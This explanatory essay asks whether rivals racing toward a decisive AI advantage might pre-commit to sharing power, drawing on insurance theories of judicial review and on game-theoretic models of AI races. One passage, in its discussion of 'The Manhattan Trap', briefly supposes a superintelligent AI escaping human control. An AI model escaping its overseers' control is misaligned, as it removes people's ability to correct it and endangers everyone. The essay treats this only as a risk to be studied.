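# Why rivals racing for decisive AI advantage might commit in advance to share power

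## Constitutional limits as insurance against losing power

A constitutional limit is a rule that stops those who govern from doing something they could otherwise do. It may cap the length of a term, give a minority a veto, or leave the final decision on some question to a body the government does not control. Scholars have mostly studied one such body, a court with the power of judicial review, which can strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002), Ginsburg counted 66 systems of judicial review that countries adopted or revived in the two decades after 1980.

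The people who write constitutions are mostly politicians, so it is not obvious why they would create courts that can block politicians' decisions. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, sharpened the puzzle by comparing judges with bureaucrats. Both carry out policy on behalf of elected politicians, who watch bureaucrats closely and discipline the ones who stray. Yet in many countries politicians leave judges alone, even when the judges block the programmes that won the last election. Insurance theory's answer is that power-holders accept limits when they expect they may lose power and fear what a successor could do to them, because a court that can restrain them can also restrain the successor.

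The same reasoning may apply to the companies and states now competing to build advanced AI. Some people in and around that competition think it could end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nobody knows who would gain such a lead first. A rival that might lose therefore has reason to want limits on whoever wins, and might accept the same limits on itself in return. Such a bargain would be a power-sharing commitment, an advance promise that the eventual winner will leave others a defined share of control, resources or veto rights. Political parties have long made roughly similar bargains, but they can usually compete again after losing an election, while a rival that loses to a decisive strategic advantage may not get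 another chance.

### Elections, courts and the fear of losing

Ramseyer (1994) argued in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* that judicial independence depends on politicians expecting elections to continue and the party in office not to keep winning them. If either expectation fails, politicians do better with judges they can control. A party that tolerates independent judges has less influence on policy while it governs, because it has to work with judges its predecessors appointed, but it keeps some influence after it leaves office.

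Japan is the best-known illustration of the argument. The Liberal Democratic Party controlled the Japanese parliament from 1955 to 1993 and had good reason to expect to stay in power. Japanese lower-court judges move to a new post every three years or so, and a personnel office under the Supreme Court decides where they go and how fast their pay rises. Ramseyer and Rasmusen followed the careers of about 400 of these judges. Those who deferred to the ruling party in politically charged disputes later got better posts than those who did not, and those who issued injunctions against the national government got worse ones. In the United States, where the parties alternate in power, most federal judges stay in the same city at the same pay as their peers, whatever they decide.

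Then the ruling party lost power. It returned to government within a year as part of a coalition and regained the premiership in 1996, but it could no longer count on winning elections. The theory predicts that a party in this position will loosen its control of the courts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2005), in *The Case for Managed Judges*, looked for this change and found surprisingly little of it. The personnel office went on managing judges' careers much as before. Less than a year out of office may have been too short to change the party's behavior. Still, the prediction failed in the theory's main example, as reported by the scholar who first proposed the theory.

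In the 2002 article and a book the following year, Ginsburg extended the idea from the everyday management of judges to the moment when politicians write a constitution. He described drafting as a two-stage game in which the drafters choose institutions and then fight an election whose result depends partly on luck. Drafters who expect to win want few limits on their power, but those who think they may lose want somewhere to challenge the winner, and a court provides this at a much lower cost than a second legislative chamber. The court need not work perfectly to be worth having, since, as Ginsburg pointed out, people buy insurance even though insurers sometimes go bankrupt. The prospect of a court can also save a constitutional bargain that would otherwise collapse, because parties will sign a deal under which they might lose if losing is survivable.

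An older theory made the opposite prediction about who builds strong courts. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that independent courts hold later legislatures to earlier bargains, which makes a politician's promise worth more when it is made. Ginsburg called this view pre-commitment. It implies that a dominant party has the most need of a strong court, because its weaker partners will not sign a deal without reassurance, whereas the insurance view implies that it has the least. In an AI race, pre-commitment would predict promises from a clear leader who must reassure everyone else, while insurance would predict them from evenly matched rivals.

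France shows the insurance pattern within a single country. Charles de Gaulle, confident of his popularity, gave the Fifth Republic a constitutional council that could review a law only if one of a few high officials asked it to, and only before the law took effect. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party headed a coalition and could expect to lose office soon, gave parliamentary minorities the right to refer laws to the council, and opposition deputies have used it constantly since.

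Ramseyer and Ginsburg said little about what keeps the arrangement going. Stephenson (2003) addressed this in *When the Devil Turns …* by modelling an independent court as a device through which competing parties enforce restraint on each other, term after term. He found that the parties keep supporting the court only if the political system is competitive enough, the court's rulings are moderate enough, and the parties are risk averse and forward looking.

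A toy example with invented numbers, much simpler than Stephenson's model, shows where these conditions come from. Two parties contest an election every term. If the winner governs without restraint, the term is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the winner obeys the courts, the term is worth 7 to the winner and 4 to the loser. The total is higher under restraint because the parties are risk averse, so they value a secure share more than an even gamble on everything. A party with an even chance in each election averages 5.5 per term with restraint and 5 without. If it wins and ignores the courts, it gains 3 immediately, but if its opponent responds by abandoning restraint for good, it loses an average of 0.5 in every later term. The winner will then obey the courts only if it values each coming term at about 86 percent or more of the one before it.

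If one party expects to win 60 percent of elections, its average payoff is 5.8 with restraint and 6 without, so no amount of patience will make it obey. A harsher court has a similar effect. If rulings cut the winner's payoff from 7 to 6 without helping the loser more, even evenly matched parties gain nothing from restraint. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of unequal odds, since its holder expects to win every later contest.

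### Chance, severity and premium

In Ginsburg's model, a constitution's designers choose judicial review if their chance of losing power, multiplied by the harm they would suffer from losing it, exceeds what they would give up by accepting an independent court. What they would give up is the insurance premium, meaning whatever a limit takes from its makers while they still hold power. For a government, that means being unable to pass some laws or silence some opponents.

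Later researchers who used the theory mostly used the closeness of elections to measure the chance of losing, and left out how severe the loss would be. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, objected that nobody buys insurance based on probability alone. A sole breadwinner with a large family and a single person without dependents may face the same risk of death, but only the breadwinner is likely to want much life insurance. The table applies the inequality to three imaginary governments, each facing a premium of 20.

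| Government | Chance of losing power | Harm a court would prevent | Expected harm prevented | Accepts a court at a premium of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, in a country that jails former leaders | 10% | 100 | 10 | No |
| Insecure, in a country that leaves them in peace | 50% | 10 | 5 | No |
| Insecure, in a country that jails former leaders | 50% | 100 | 50 | Yes |

If the premium rises to 60, the third government declines as well. A risk-averse government would accept a premium somewhat above the expected harm, as homeowners do when they buy insurance, but Ginsburg's theory does not depend on risk aversion. Even a party that is indifferent to risk gains from limits on whoever holds office if it is more likely than not to be out of office itself.

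He also noticed a side effect that insurers call moral hazard. A party that knows a court will protect it if it loses may work less hard to win. This is a minor drawback in an election, but in a technological race where haste adds danger, it could be one of the better reasons to agree to limits in advance.

Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguished three kinds of constitutional insurance. Power insurance protects a losing party's ability to compete again, for instance by stopping the winner from rewriting the election rules. Policy insurance protects what the party did in office from wholesale repeal. Personal insurance protects its leaders from prison, exile or worse. A constitution may provide one kind without another, as when a court shields a former president from a trumped-up prosecution but does nothing while the new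 government dismantles his programme. Mexico's ruling party strengthened the country's Supreme Court in 1994 as its hold on power weakened, and South Africa's parties agreed on a constitutional court before the country's first democratic election, but they were not all seeking the same protection. A laggard in an AI race would presumably care most about power insurance, since a rival's decisive strategic advantage could exclude it permanently.

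The insurance analogy also suggests that people may not insure against a disaster they consider very unlikely, however severe it would be. Homeowners on the lower Mississippi insure against floods, which are fairly likely and expensive, and the law requires them to. Few people on the Pacific Northwest coast buy earthquake insurance, although a full rupture of the offshore fault would be a catastrophe, because, as Epperly and Zeng observe, they think it so improbable. A developer confident of winning would likewise see little need to insure against losing power.

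### Adopting a limit and obeying it

The reasons given so far for adopting a limit may not be reasons for a later winner to obey it. When the parties sign, none of them knows who will win, so the limit suits them all as insurance against losing. After the contest, the winner no longer needs that insurance, but the limit still restricts its power.

Scholars of international relations call it a commitment problem when a promise that suits everyone today may not suit the stronger party once power has shifted. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon made this one of his central explanations for why states fight when a negotiated settlement would spare both sides the destruction. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it is content with the present terms, because it cannot trust the rising state to keep to them later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert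 Powell found the same mechanism behind several apparently different causes of conflict and traced it to large, rapid shifts of power.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and 100 again next year. The stronger state could fight now and take control, which would be worth 70 a year to it and 10 a year to its opponent, with the rest lost to destruction. By next year the weaker state will have overtaken it, and the declining state could then extract at most 30 by threatening war. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer all 100 this year but can credibly promise only 30 next year. That total of 130 is less than the 140 from fighting, so the declining state attacks. Both would be better off if the rising state could bind itself to give the declining state 75 in each year. It would gladly promise this, but without a binding commitment it would break the promise next year.

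A slower shift in power would leave room for a deal, because what the declining state can seize now would be closer to what it can demand later. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and a decisive strategic advantage would be about the largest shift imaginable.

A credible commitment is a promise others believe because breaking it later would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. One way to achieve this is third-party enforcement, in which a body outside the bargain, such as a court, a regulator or another state, punishes a breach. For a constitution, that usually leaves the question of why the government would obey the court, which has no army and depends on the government for its budget. Levinson (2011) therefore treats constitutional limits as political commitments, whose durability depends on how institutions become entrenched.

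The alternative is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of its own interest. Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) gives the classic electoral version, in which losing parties accept the result because they expect a fair chance to win a later election and prefer that chance to a fight. Barry Weingast's 1997 article on the foundations of the rule of law explains how citizens can restrain a ruler. A ruler can usually survive the anger of one group if another stays loyal, so rulers abuse groups one at a time. Limits hold when the groups agree in advance on what counts as a violation and all resist it, including those it does not affect. A constitution helps by defining the limits publicly. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) applies similar reasoning to new democracies, where upper chambers, vetoes and other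 checks on the majority make each important group better off keeping the bargain than breaking it.

Ginsburg argued that a later government will usually put up with a constitution's limits because constitutions are hard to amend and manipulating courts is politically damaging. That is true in many countries most of the time. But the damage comes from legislators who withhold their votes, voters who punish the attack, and officials who refuse an order. The argument therefore assumes that such people still have some power after the contest is over, which is in doubt if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Przeworski and Weingast don't solve this problem, because Przeworski's account depends on the losers having a next election and Weingast's depends on citizens being able to bring a ruler down.

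### Tests across countries

The communist governments of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union fell within a few years of each other, and nearly all of their successors set up constitutional courts, which gave Ginsburg something close to a natural comparison. For eighteen post-communist countries, including Mongolia, he recorded how many judges sat on each court, how long their terms were, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases to it. He measured dominance by the gap in seat shares between the largest and second-largest party or bloc. A wide gap meant that one party or bloc had been fairly sure of governing. He then regressed each feature on that gap alone.

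All the results were in the direction the insurance theory predicts. Each additional ten percentage points in the leading party's margin was associated with about one fewer judge on the court, a statistically significant result (t = −2.30). Terms were shorter and access was narrower where one party dominated, but neither result was statistically significant (t = −1.22 and −1.03). An index combining all three features gave the strongest result (t = −2.47). Individual cases also fit the theory. Bulgaria and Romania, where communists stayed organised and wrote constitutions quickly, restricted access to their courts, while Hungary, where the party system was fragmented, let almost anyone petition its court.

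This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just eighteen countries. For most of them, Ginsburg had to measure party strength at the first election after the constitution, which assumes that the drafters foresaw the result. The number of judges is also an odd measure of a court's strength, and much of the finding depends on it. Armenia, which had a dominant party and life terms for judges, does not fit the pattern at all.

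Most importantly, the regression measures whether countries adopted constitutional limits, not whether those limits lasted. On paper, Hungary's constitutional court was the most accessible in the region, but after the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws and added judges. Fidesz could do this with far less power than a decisive strategic advantage would give.

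Epperly and Zeng came closer to measuring obedience, because they looked at how independent courts were in practice. Their data cover 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, with more than 2,200 country-years (one country in one year). They measured severity as the share of a country's leaders since the Second World War who had suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office. In 1970 that share was above 60 percent in Venezuela, 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India. It was above zero in 43 percent of country-years, and averaged one in three in those country-years.

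The study measures demand for insurance by multiplying an index of political competition, which runs from 0 to 1, by one plus the share of former leaders who were punished. If two countries both score 0.4 on competition, demand for insurance is 0.8 in the one that punished all its former leaders and 0.4 in the one that punished none. Adding one keeps the product from falling to zero in countries that have punished no former leaders, where losing office still carries some risk.

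Demand for insurance had a strong positive relationship with judicial independence (p < 0.001). The models compared each country with itself over time, which removes fixed national differences such as legal tradition. The result barely changed when Epperly and Zeng controlled for income and the age of the democracy.

Causation may also run the other way, because independent courts may keep former leaders out of prison and so partly explain a low record of punishment. Epperly and Zeng therefore used instrumental variables, a technique that uses only the part of a cause that comes from an outside source. Their instrument for the chance of losing office was oil production, since governments with oil money can spend without taxing and tend to survive elections. For severity, they used the treatment of former leaders in neighbouring countries, which a president can observe. A second instrument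 replaced oil with foreign aid. With both in the model, a move from the first quartile of demand (0.37) to the third (0.57) went with a rise of one standard deviation in judicial independence, about as much as several Latin American judiciaries changed over their countries' years of democracy.

The instruments' validity is debatable. Both must affect courts only through incumbents' electoral security, but oil money could also affect them in other ways, such as through corruption, and a regional wave of prosecutions could spread ideas about courts across borders. The Sargan test, a statistical check on this assumption, gave p = 0.08, which narrowly passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

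Even a flawless version would leave a third of the calculation untested. The premium, which is what a government gives up by accepting an independent court, does not vary in these data because nobody has found a way to measure it. The data also record what courts could do, but not why politicians let them do it. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, Boston and colleagues (2023) offer a model in which nobody sets out to buy insurance. Competition makes legislatures ineffective, so they leave policy unmade and cannot discipline judges, and courts fill the gap. Because this model also links competition to independent courts, telling the two explanations apart takes evidence about what politicians knew and wanted when they made the choice, which means case histories.

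The data also don't cover winners who can no longer lose, because every country-year in the sample is a democracy with elections to come. Epperly and Zeng deliberately limited their measure to defeat at the polls and left out removal by force, noting that law offers little protection against it.

Constitutional limits are useful as insurance only if they protect leaders who lose power, and the evidence on this point is better. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2013) found that former leaders were less likely to be punished where courts were more independent, in young and old democracies and in rich and poor countries.

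### Elites who keep control, and incumbents who fear defeat

Ran Hirschl interprets many of the same episodes less charitably. He argues that established elites create strong courts when they see their majority slipping. They move important decisions to judges who share their background and values, so that their preferences stay in force after they lose voters' support. The transfer protects only one side, and it may be aimed at the people who are about to win.

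Israel is the contested case. For decades a secular elite of European Jewish descent dominated its politics. After the late 1970s, power alternated between the Labor and Likud parties, and religious parties and new immigrants made outcomes harder to predict. In 1992 secular politicians passed two Basic Laws that empowered the courts to strike down legislation. Ginsburg, citing Hirschl's work, treats the episode as insurance under uncertainty. But Ginsburg also says that judicial review was attractive because it would protect the secular elite's values from future attack, which is more or less what Hirschl says.

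The two accounts differ on who should control appointments. Someone who may be on either side of the next dispute wants a neutral referee, and Ginsburg argued that a court chosen by one body alone loses its appeal as insurance. An elite entrenching itself wants friendly judges and a selection method that will keep producing them. But Ginsburg also wrote that designers favour judicial review more strongly the more loyal they expect the judges to be, so his theory is compatible with some of the behaviour Hirschl describes.

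American state legislatures offer a cruder example. *Gerryshopping* (Sopko, 2026) describes majorities that change the structure, jurisdiction or membership of state courts to influence which judges will hear challenges to their laws, and so protect their policies after an electoral defeat. Sopko rightly calls this policy insurance, but the majorities share no power with anyone. There is the same reason to doubt that an AI developer is sharing power when it announces a check on itself and then picks the people who will do the checking.

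Another objection accepts that politicians fear losing but denies that this fear makes them more willing to limit their own power. Maria Popova compared Russia and Ukraine during the parliamentary campaigns of 2002 and 2003. Ukraine's elections were more competitive, yet its politicians had the stronger incentive to interfere with judges, which is the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts. A government at risk of defeat can use a compliant court to stay in power. One ruling can remove a rival from the ballot or close a newspaper, and that may be enough to destroy the opposition where parties exist mainly to serve their leaders.

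*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (Aydın 2013) tested the idea on 97 democracies, using averages for 2000 to 2008. It measured judicial independence with a survey of experts and used an index of civil liberties to separate advanced from developing democracies. In a hypothetical advanced democracy, moving from the least to the most political competition raised predicted independence from about 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale. In a hypothetical developing democracy, the same move lowered it from about 6 to 2. Competition had no detectable effect across a wide middle range between the two groups. Formal constitutional guarantees, such as protected salaries, did not significantly predict independence in practice.

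Ecuador in 2004 shows both the mechanism and a limit to it. After surviving an attempt to impeach him for corruption, President Lucio Gutiérrez accused the Supreme Court of loyalty to his opponents and, with his allies in Congress, replaced 27 of its 31 judges. The new court dropped charges against two former presidents, riots followed, and Congress removed Gutiérrez from office. He had wrongly judged the risk of a public backlash to be low.

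Defenders of the insurance theory reply that Aydın compares countries at a single period, and countries differ in many ways besides competition. Epperly and Zeng follow the same countries over decades and find the positive relationship the theory predicts. Epperly also argues in *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies* that the definition of democracy matters, because a loose one includes regimes whose elections do not really threaten the incumbent. Ginsburg wrote that autocrats have no need for judicial review, but Epperly (2012) extended the insurance argument to them in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*. Davis (2024) argues in *The Case for Independent Courts* that an autocrat at risk of losing office also gains from courts that could protect him afterwards.

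These replies weaken Aydın's finding but don't refute Popova's point. Governments can influence their chance of losing power, which the theory treats as outside their control. A ruler who fears prison can establish an independent court or put the same effort into never leaving office, and the worse the prison, the stronger the case for both. The choice seems to depend on whether the ruler can hold on by foul means and what the consequences would be. In an advanced democracy, holding on this way is difficult and voters punish the attempt. A contestant in an AI race faces no such voters and can make losing less likely by racing harder.

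At the end of their study, Epperly and Zeng suggest that the theory's predictions might reverse when each side regards the other's victory as an existential threat and thinks the court has already taken a side. Fear of losing could then turn politicians against independent courts.

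## What a sharing deal would be worth to rivals in an AI race

A party that may lose the next election can look at past governments to judge what a court would be worth to it. Rivals in an AI race have less evidence, because nobody has yet won or lost one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a simple model of the decision they face in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

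In the model, the United States and China compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and without a deal exactly one of them gets it. The winner then controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser controls 1. Both sides believe the United States would win with probability p and China with probability 1 − p. They can instead agree in advance to divide the 10,000 units. Forethought chose these two powers because the stakes between them would be so high, but the arithmetic would be the same for two companies.

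### What each side would accept

The value of a deal depends on how much each side cares about additional units once it has many. Forethought assumes base-10 logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. One unit has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, 100 units have 2, and 10,000 units have 4. Anyone with these preferences is very averse to risk, because going from 5,000 units to 10,000 adds only 0.30, while falling from 5,000 to 1 subtracts 3.70.

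Without a deal, the United States gets a utility of 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 4p. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as highly as this gamble, is 10^(4p) units. China's is 10^(4(1−p)). At even odds both come to 10², or 100 units. Each side would therefore give up an even chance of 10,000 units for anything above a guaranteed 100. Together they need only 200 units to be as well off as in the race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide however they like. In general:

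Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the United States wins | US certainty equivalent | Chinese certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If the two sides are equally likely to win, both prefer any division that gives each more than 1 percent of the total to racing. An even split remains acceptable to both until one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92.5 percent, where its certainty equivalent reaches 5,000, or half the total. A country could therefore have a 90 percent chance of winning and still prefer an even split to racing. Above 92.5 percent, the favourite wants more than half, and at 99 percent it would need at least 91 percent of the total.

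### Why the surplus shrinks with delay

Forethought argues that rivals who wait to learn more about who is ahead should expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the odds are now. The argument starts from the fact that both sides' best estimate of tomorrow's odds must equal today's estimate. If they expected the odds to move towards the United States, they would already have raised their estimate of its chances. Mathematicians call such an estimate a martingale.

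The surplus is also a concave function of p, highest at even odds and falling more and more steeply towards either extreme. A move away from even odds therefore lowers the surplus by more than an equal move towards them raises it. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance, so the surplus is 8,409, and that news next year will move its chance to either 65 or 95 percent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,577 or 3,689, which averages 6,633. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about concave functions, the average surplus after the news is lower than the surplus before it for any starting odds and any news that could change them.

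The fall in the surplus overstates the harm from delay, however, because the two sides divide the same 10,000 units whenever they sign. Much of the fall reflects the favourite's growing bargaining power, and the favourite gains what the laggard loses. But uncertainty about the terms they will eventually get hurts both sides.

Suppose in the same example they always split the surplus evenly. If they sign today, the favourite gets 5,789 units and the laggard 4,211. If they wait, the favourite will get either 5,186 or 8,154, a gamble it values at 6,503, and the laggard will get either 4,814 or 1,846, which it values at 2,981. These values total 9,484, so waiting loses them 516 units between them, less than a third of the fall in the surplus. The favourite would rather wait than accept 5,789 today, but the laggard could offer it 6,700 today, and both would do better than by waiting. Forethought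 also concludes, in general terms, that the side that is behind can offer the leader enough to make signing early worthwhile.

### Changing the assumptions

The size of the surplus depends on how averse to risk the rivals are. If two rivals value every unit equally, an even chance of winning is worth 5,000.5 units to each of them. Their demands then add up to 10,001, one more than there is to share, so there is no surplus at even odds or any others. With square-root utility, which implies less risk aversion than logarithmic utility, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900.

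Nobody knows which of these best describes how a government or a company would choose. A state that mainly wants security and prosperity for its people could have both with a small fraction of the resources a decisive winner would control, so it should be very risk averse. A leader who wants to shape as much of the future as possible may value the last unit of resources nearly as much as the first. Forethought makes a similar point about people with impartial moral goals, who may value resources more linearly. Two rival leaders who valued resources this way would gain little from agreeing to share them.

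The value of a sharing deal depends as much on what happens to the loser as on attitudes to risk. If the loser could count on keeping 1,000 units while the winner took 9,000, each side would value an even gamble at 3,000, and the surplus from sharing would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. Epperly and Zeng argued that how severe losing would be matters in the same way for governments.

Forethought also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but competitors tend to be optimistic about their own chances. With logarithmic utility, if each side puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5 percent, each demands more than half and no split satisfies both. That would be an extraordinary disagreement. With square-root utility, no split satisfies both if each puts its own chance above about 70 percent, which two confident AI developers might well do.

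Under logarithmic utility, a winner that breaks its promise to split evenly gains only 0.30 in utility, so a 7.5 percent chance of retaliation that left it with 1 unit would be enough to deter it. Under linear utility, it gains 5,000 units, and the chance of such retaliation would have to be about 50 percent. In either case, a winner that nobody can retaliate against does better by breaking its promise.

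A promise that may not be kept can still be worth having. If both sides race as hard as before and the winner then refuses to share, the loser is no worse off than if it had never signed. Signing becomes risky when a party slows down because it is relying on the deal. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, but the honest side's chance falls to 25 percent if it holds back while its rival cheats. The honest side's expected utility is 2 without a deal, 3.70 if both keep it, and 1 if the rival cheats. Signing is then worthwhile only if the probability that the rival will keep the deal is at least about 0.37. If cheating meant certain defeat for the honest side, that threshold would be 0.54. By the same reasoning, a developer that pledges to share but keeps racing at full speed has given up very little so far.

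### A contest without a rematch

The parties in Stephenson's model obey the courts because they expect to alternate in power. Rivals in an AI race may sign a sharing deal for the same reasons as constitution-makers, but the winner would lack this reason to comply, because the holder of a decisive strategic advantage never needs to fear losing again. This is the most important difference between an AI race and the electoral competition that insurance theory describes.

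Forethought recognises that once a party is confident it could take nearly everything by defecting, sanctions and damage to its reputation will matter little to it. Its main suggestion is to prevent that moment by splitting one large bargain into a long series of small ones. The two powers would grow in proportion to each other, and each would answer a small violation with a small retaliation. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, both care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive.

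The last condition makes a large difference. Suppose each side has 5,000 units, and a side that cheats could seize at most 250 before its rival responds. With logarithmic utility, the cheater gains 0.02. If its rival catches it and they return to an even race, it loses 1.70, so even a 2 percent chance of getting caught should deter it.

Cold War arms control worked partly on this principle. The SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, relied on satellites and inspections to reveal violations, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought worries that an AI agreement would be more fragile, because a party might secretly build the technology it needed to break away.

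### Pledging the winnings

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a commitment by companies to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether firms would want to join and whether they would stay. They added the clause to a well-known model of AI races that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

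Each firm in that model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would destroy the prize for everyone. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with a disaster, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a winner with a narrow lead and high enmity chooses little safety.

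A Windfall Clause makes losing less bad, because the donated part of the prize goes to causes that winners and losers both value to some extent. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and no clause, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If both firms have pledged half the prize to causes that each values at 80 percent of what the money would be worth in its own hands, the effective enmity falls to 0.28 under Bova and colleagues' formula, and safety rises to 0.72. The prize is then worth 0.9 to the winner instead of 1, but the much lower risk of disaster raises the winner's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.65.

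Firms can therefore gain from giving money away, even though these payoffs are linear and include no risk aversion, because doing so helps avoid a disaster. In the baseline case, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead both gain from pledging the entire prize, as long as they consider the donations no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The benefit is larger in more dangerous races. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, which keeps firms from holding back while others sign.

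Whether firms would stay is less certain. Bova and colleagues compared firms that join before anyone knows who is ahead with firms that decide afterwards, and concluded that those that joined early would rarely want to leave. Their equations allow an important exception. A firm whose lead is larger than the enmity can be completely safe and still win, so the clause only costs it money and it would rather not have one. When the two firms in the baseline case draw their capabilities at random, one has a lead this large about 56 percent of the time.

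The model also ends when one firm wins, so it doesn't cover whether the winner keeps its pledge. In the example above, the winner would gain 0.1 by keeping the money once the danger had passed. If both firms expect this, the pledge doesn't ease the race, and safety goes back to 0.4. The paper mentions O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that a firm with a windfall could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. It expresses the hope that firms with so much to gain will find a credible way to commit themselves, but doesn't model one. Even a winner that honoured the clause would give away only money and keep control of the technology.

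### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader could share some of its progress during the race without agreeing to share the final prize. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such a bargain between two states. In the model, each state accumulates ordinary AI discoveries that are useful straight away. One of these, which nobody can identify in advance, will turn out to be a breakthrough that gives its discoverer a large and lasting advantage. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states.

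Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, both return to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry that the laggard will overtake it. Accidents are also less frequent because only one side is experimenting.

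Whether both sides will agree depends on the size of the gap between them. In one numerical example, they cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. Raising the stakes of the breakthrough can make cooperation more likely, because the leader then worries more about a rival that is further behind.

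Cash payments can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. Expecting this, the laggard will start racing before the payments end, which gives the leader a reason to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal may fail from the start. Sharing discoveries avoids this problem by keeping the laggard able to return to the race. For other parameter values in the model, only cash works.

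Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians disagree about whether the United States intended this as a trade. In Stafford and Trager's model, this kind of deal holds without an outside authority, but only while the race lasts. The leader does not share the final breakthrough, and neither side has any moves left once it arrives. The laggard accepts this from the start, giving up the prize in return for a steady supply of lesser technology. The bargain therefore prevents a race but does not protect the loser from the winner.

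### Fear of losing and fear of catastrophe

A leader far ahead of its rival has little fear of losing, but in Stafford and Trager's model it may keep sharing if accidents are harmful enough, because it wants to stop the laggard from causing more of them. In the Forethought model, no catastrophe can occur, and rivals want a share of what the winner gets because they fear losing. They lose interest as they become surer of winning. Fear of a shared catastrophe gives even a rival that is certain to win a reason to want everyone to be careful, but it gives that rival no reason to share the prize afterwards.

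In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-known case that danger should stop states from racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that the advantage would make racing extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. An AI that could defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

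They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the chance would have to be at least one in two, and if it were above 10, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do. Someone who believes that the winner could keep its AI under control and rule safely would set that payoff above 10.

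Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could help, because they think no realistic commitment between states could carry a penalty large enough to deter betrayal when survival is at stake. They favour verification, which lets each state see that the other is holding back but doesn't change the payoffs. Their objection applies to treaties backed by ordinary penalties. A sharing deal might avoid it by lowering the stakes, since a state that was sure to keep its independence and a third of all resources would not be fighting for survival. But it would have to trust the future winner to honour those terms, and verification cannot help with that once someone has won.

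Fear of catastrophe can restrain rivals without any promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of what safety research can handle. The further ahead the leading firm gets, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leading firm pauses at a chosen distance and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

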